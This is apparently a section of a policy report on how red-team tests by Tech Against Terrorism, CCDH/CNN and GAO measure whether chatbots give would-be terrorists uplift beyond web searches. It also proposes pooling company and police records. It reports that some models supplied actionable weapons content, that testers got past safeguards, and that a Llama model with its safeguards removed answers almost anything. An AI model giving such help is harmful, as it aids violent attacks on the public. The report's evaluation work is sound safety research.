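Whether a chatbot's answer gives uplift depends on what the user could have found without AI. For example, a chatbot can tell a user where a city's busiest station is, but so could a map. The tests differed greatly in how they treated what users could find without AI.

| Test | How the testers judged help | Comparison with a web search |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism | Graders scored each answer for usable assistance | Software ran matching searches, and graders scored the difference |
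| CCDH and CNN | The chatbot gave advice on such things as targets and weapons | None in the reported scores |
| GAO | Experts and investigators checked that the plan was feasible | The information "wasn't new", but the chatbots were faster |

Tech Against Terrorism used the best method of the three. It had software run the equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and measured how much more each model supplied. By this standard, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate content detailed enough to act on.

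The baseline could be wrong in either direction. A program may search more thoroughly than a frightened 16-year-old would, so the test may understate what the teenager gains. But militants also learn from manuals, forums and experienced comrades, which the searches may not reach, so the test may overstate what they gain. The test also measures the quality of information, and better information may not make an attack more likely to succeed.

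GAO found that chatbots could assemble known information into a viable plan within hours "rather than weeks or months". Its investigators prompted the chatbots and checked the results, so the longer period appears to be an estimate rather than a measurement of how long a second team took with a search engine. The claim is plausible because language models are good at gathering and sorting information.

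In its reply to CCDH, Google said its current model had offered nothing "actionable" beyond what is available in a library or on the open web. That is the right comparison, but Google made it in an internal review that outsiders could not check. CCDH's scores measure how willing chatbots were to discuss an attack, not whether their answers added to what was already available. That willingness may encourage an attacker even where the information adds nothing.

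### From a helpful answer to an attack

Someone who wants to turn a chatbot's answer into an attack still has to judge whether the answer is right, get what the plan requires, do the physical work, avoid attracting attention and go through with the attack.

The tests cover only the early steps of this sequence. CCDH's ended when the chatbot answered. In GAO's, experts also confirmed that the plans were sound. An amateur would not have a bomb squad commander to ask, so GAO's investigators showed that an expert can recognize a good answer, but not whether a beginner can. Tech Against Terrorism's graders likewise checked accuracy for the user, whereas Boko Haram's members had to sort good answers from bad ones without such help.

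Safeguards may also matter after a user has got around them. GAO's investigators triggered a safeguard on every chatbot. A real plotter who did the same could have come to the attention of the police, provided someone at the company noticed, judged it serious and reported it.

Sources disagree about how much the early steps matter. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, and that AI models are beginning to close the capability gap. If so, better chatbot answers should eventually lead to more attacks. But CSIS lists field experience, money and trust among what attackers lack, and written tests of AI models don't measure these.

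Hadley describes every figure in his pilot as a lower bound because the questions were so simple. That is right for how much the models will disclose, since a persistent user would get more. But the figures are neither a lower bound on real-world harm nor an estimate of it, because some people who get a dangerous answer will misunderstand it, lose interest or fail to find materials. Hadley wants testers to score willingness and uplift separately, since a model that agrees to help but answers badly has a different fault from one that answers well when it should refuse.

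This difference matters for models without safeguards. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B with its safeguards removed will answer almost anything, but it is a small model from 2024, and Hadley notes that removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse. A safety score of 3 out of 100 is therefore much better evidence of how readily the model would help a terrorist than of how good the help would be.

### What pooled data would add

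Rebecca Hersman has proposed an AI threat fusion center where officials and AI companies would share threat information under rules that protect classified intelligence and company secrets. According to the Washington Examiner, she wants the center to produce "threat-informed risk assessments" of how extremist groups use AI or may try to. The center would also test models in secret, which would reduce the risk of publishing something useful to attackers.

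Anthropic says it already shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate, and OpenAI says it works with law enforcement when it detects misuse. A permanent center would let information flow in both directions, so a company could learn what happened to a user it had banned.

Another invented example shows the value of comparing company and police records. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts in a year for violent planning, and police know of 20 plotters. Neither side can tell from its own records how good the company's detection is. If 8 people appear on both lists, the company flagged 40% of the known plotters, and fewer than 1% of the accounts it flagged belonged to known plotters. For those 8, analysts could also compare the chatbot's answers with the seized equipment to judge whether the plotters had followed them.

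Cases such as the Delhi explosion need this kind of comparison because OpenAI would hold any conversations and Indian investigators would hold the physical evidence. An American center would help only if foreign police took part. Researchers could also use pooled records to check Juelich's interviews and remove double counting from the lists of plots. With enough cases, police files on plotters who did not use AI would provide the comparison group that public datasets lack.

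In a letter of 17 March 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to examine what is known about how AI has changed violent extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities, and how agencies work with technology companies to detect extremists' use of AI. GAO's covert test addressed a different request and does not answer either question, because no extremist took part in it.

Pooling company records would not reveal private use of open-weight models, since no company holds records of it, or plotters whom nobody had noticed. Most people whom a company flags will never attack anyone, so their conversations would need strong protection from officials who are merely curious. Companies might also share less if lawyers could later use the records against them.

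Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to resolve. Hersman wants classified evaluations, which could use real intelligence about what groups are trying to do. Hadley wants specialists to publish their benchmarks so that others can compare models and criticize the methods. Testers can partly meet both aims by publishing their definitions, scores and sample sizes while withholding the dangerous questions and answers. GAO did some of this when it redacted its plans but explained how it had chosen the chatbots. However, it also concealed which chatbot gave which answer, so users could not tell the four companies apart.
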